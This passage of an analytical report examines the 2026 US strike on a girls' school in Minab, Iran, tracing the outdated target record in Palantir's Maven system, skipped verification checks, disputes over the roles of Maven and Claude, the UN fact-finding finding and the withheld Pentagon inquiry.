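According to people involved in the inquiry, staff entered the site, still classified as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Their account does not make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or whether people picked it while working in the software. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so the software could have recommended the school based on the old classification even if it worked as designed.

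In past conflicts, staffs took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in Maven within minutes. Because the schedule was compressed, the faster work did not leave more time for checking records.

#### Reviews before the strike

Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom requested target vetting, an optional check by outside agencies. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for first-day strikes, but this comment about good practice does not show whether Centcom requested it.

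The same caution applies to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources describe a human re-check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone did so in Minab.

Officials involved in the inquiry said that no member of a civilian-harm team examined the site. Such a review was not mandatory, although it had become routine. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, but commanders had also decided not to involve it in planning, so a larger team might have made no difference. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that reliance on outdated information would suggest a breakdown in safeguards that US forces had built up in recent years, including multiple intelligence sources and advice on the civilian environment.

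### The dispute over AI's part

In the first official explanations, in March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed those who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. If CNN's sources are right, the age of the record supports this view, because analysts had classified the site as military years before the Army first tried the Maven Smart System in 2020.

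Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. A suitable program might well have found the school in images or business listings if someone had set it up to look. But Maven already held the record, and nobody has reported that it flagged the site.

Bloomberg's later account, based on officials directly involved in the inquiry, gives Maven a larger role. These officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. If Maven did not check for stale records, it was as likely to show no warning for an obsolete record as for an accurate one, so the lack of a warning was no evidence that the school was a naval facility.

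Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir has employees at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, but it is not known whether any of them knew what the staff expected.

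After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify the target. One person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well the tools work without knowing how many anomalies they caught, how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. Their addition shows that Palantir could build such a check, but not that the company had earlier promised one.

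Accounts also conflict on the role of the language model Claude. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarizes documents. None of the three accounts connects Claude to the selection of the school.

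The two explanations could both be true. People left the record wrong, and others may then have assumed that Maven would catch such mistakes. CNN's account complicates this, because commanders who saw a warning and approved the target anyway could have made that error without trusting Maven. But those commanders may not have been the staff who relied on the software, and the warnings may not have appeared on Maven's screens. Commercial images and reporting by all three outlets support the claim that the record was out of date. Fewer sources, though well-placed ones, support the claim that people relied too heavily on Maven.

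### Would the missing checks have caught the error?

The answers in the last column are inferences from what each check normally involves.

| Check | What sources report | Would it probably have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a recent image | Analysts had not updated the record | Very probably, since children are visible in the yard in December 2025 |
| Link the 2019 note to the target database | The systems had no connection | Probably, if the note mentioned a school. Less likely if it described only walls |
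| Act on the database warning | Commanders bypassed it | Only if staff then examined new evidence |
| Target vetting | Unclear whether it took place | Probably, if the agencies used new images |
| Civilian-harm review | Did not take place | Probably, because it includes mapping nearby civilian places |
| Search of public sources | Analysts missed the school or failed to record it | Probably, if they searched by location |
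| Legal review | A normal step for listed targets | Probably not, because lawyers would have read the old classification |

The strongest case is for a new image, which would have shown the building's current use without depending on the old record. A public search would also have had a good chance of showing that use. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a website with photographs of the pupils and the painted walls. An analyst who searched for the Guard's navy might still have missed the website, since the search had to start from the building's location or from the schools in Minab.

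It is harder to judge whether vetting would have caught the error. Agencies with access to the 2019 note might have found it, but earlier reviews of the site had not led to a correction, and the DIA had supplied the wrong label. Asking the DIA to confirm its own record would have added little unless another analyst started from the images. The Los Angeles Times also considers it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised enough doubt. The staff doing that review would have had a more direct reason than most to ask what the painted yard was for.

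A new image, a public search and a civilian-harm review would together have been a much stronger check than any one of them alone, provided they drew on different information. If all three had relied on the old classification, they could easily have failed together.

Palantir's new tools would have the same limit. They would probably flag the school if they compared its record with recent images or the 2019 note. If they checked only for contradictions inside the target folder, they might find none, because an analyst who trusts an old record will write an assessment that matches it.

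### The UN finding

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and it judged this failure worse than negligence. The Department of Defense would not comment.

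The mission's conclusion on verification is well supported if the reports about the warnings and the recent image are correct. Commanders could answer that their legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time, and that waiting might have lost them the element of surprise. Officials said the opening strikes were meant to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. But the United States helped choose when the war began, which weakens a defense based on lack of time.

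Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, made a stronger accusation. He called the strike "deliberate" and said it was partly meant to tie up Iranian forces with rescue work, according to Michigan Public (2026). American officials quoted in the press describe the strike as a mistake. A finding of more than negligence does not settle whether the strike was deliberate, because commanders can be reckless about what a building contains without knowing that it is a school.

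### The unpublished inquiry

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Centcom then led a separate investigation and sent findings to Centcom in April. A US official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

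Three sources told Cohen that Centcom had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. The US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and one could reasonably argue that the DIA should not judge a failure it played a part in. One of the three sources disagreed, saying that the review and the investigation could have run at the same time and that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year, a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the agency's director later lost his job.

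In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress. The Straits Times reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. By early December, no news organization appeared to have reported its release.

According to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), an Iranian vice president said in November that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and took the story from Iran's state broadcaster, so the claim needs confirmation from the courts.

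The secrecy also affects later strikes. Cohen's sources said Centcom let only a handful of officers see what service members had told investigators. American forces were still attacking targets in Iran in July, and most of the people choosing those targets could not read the interviews.
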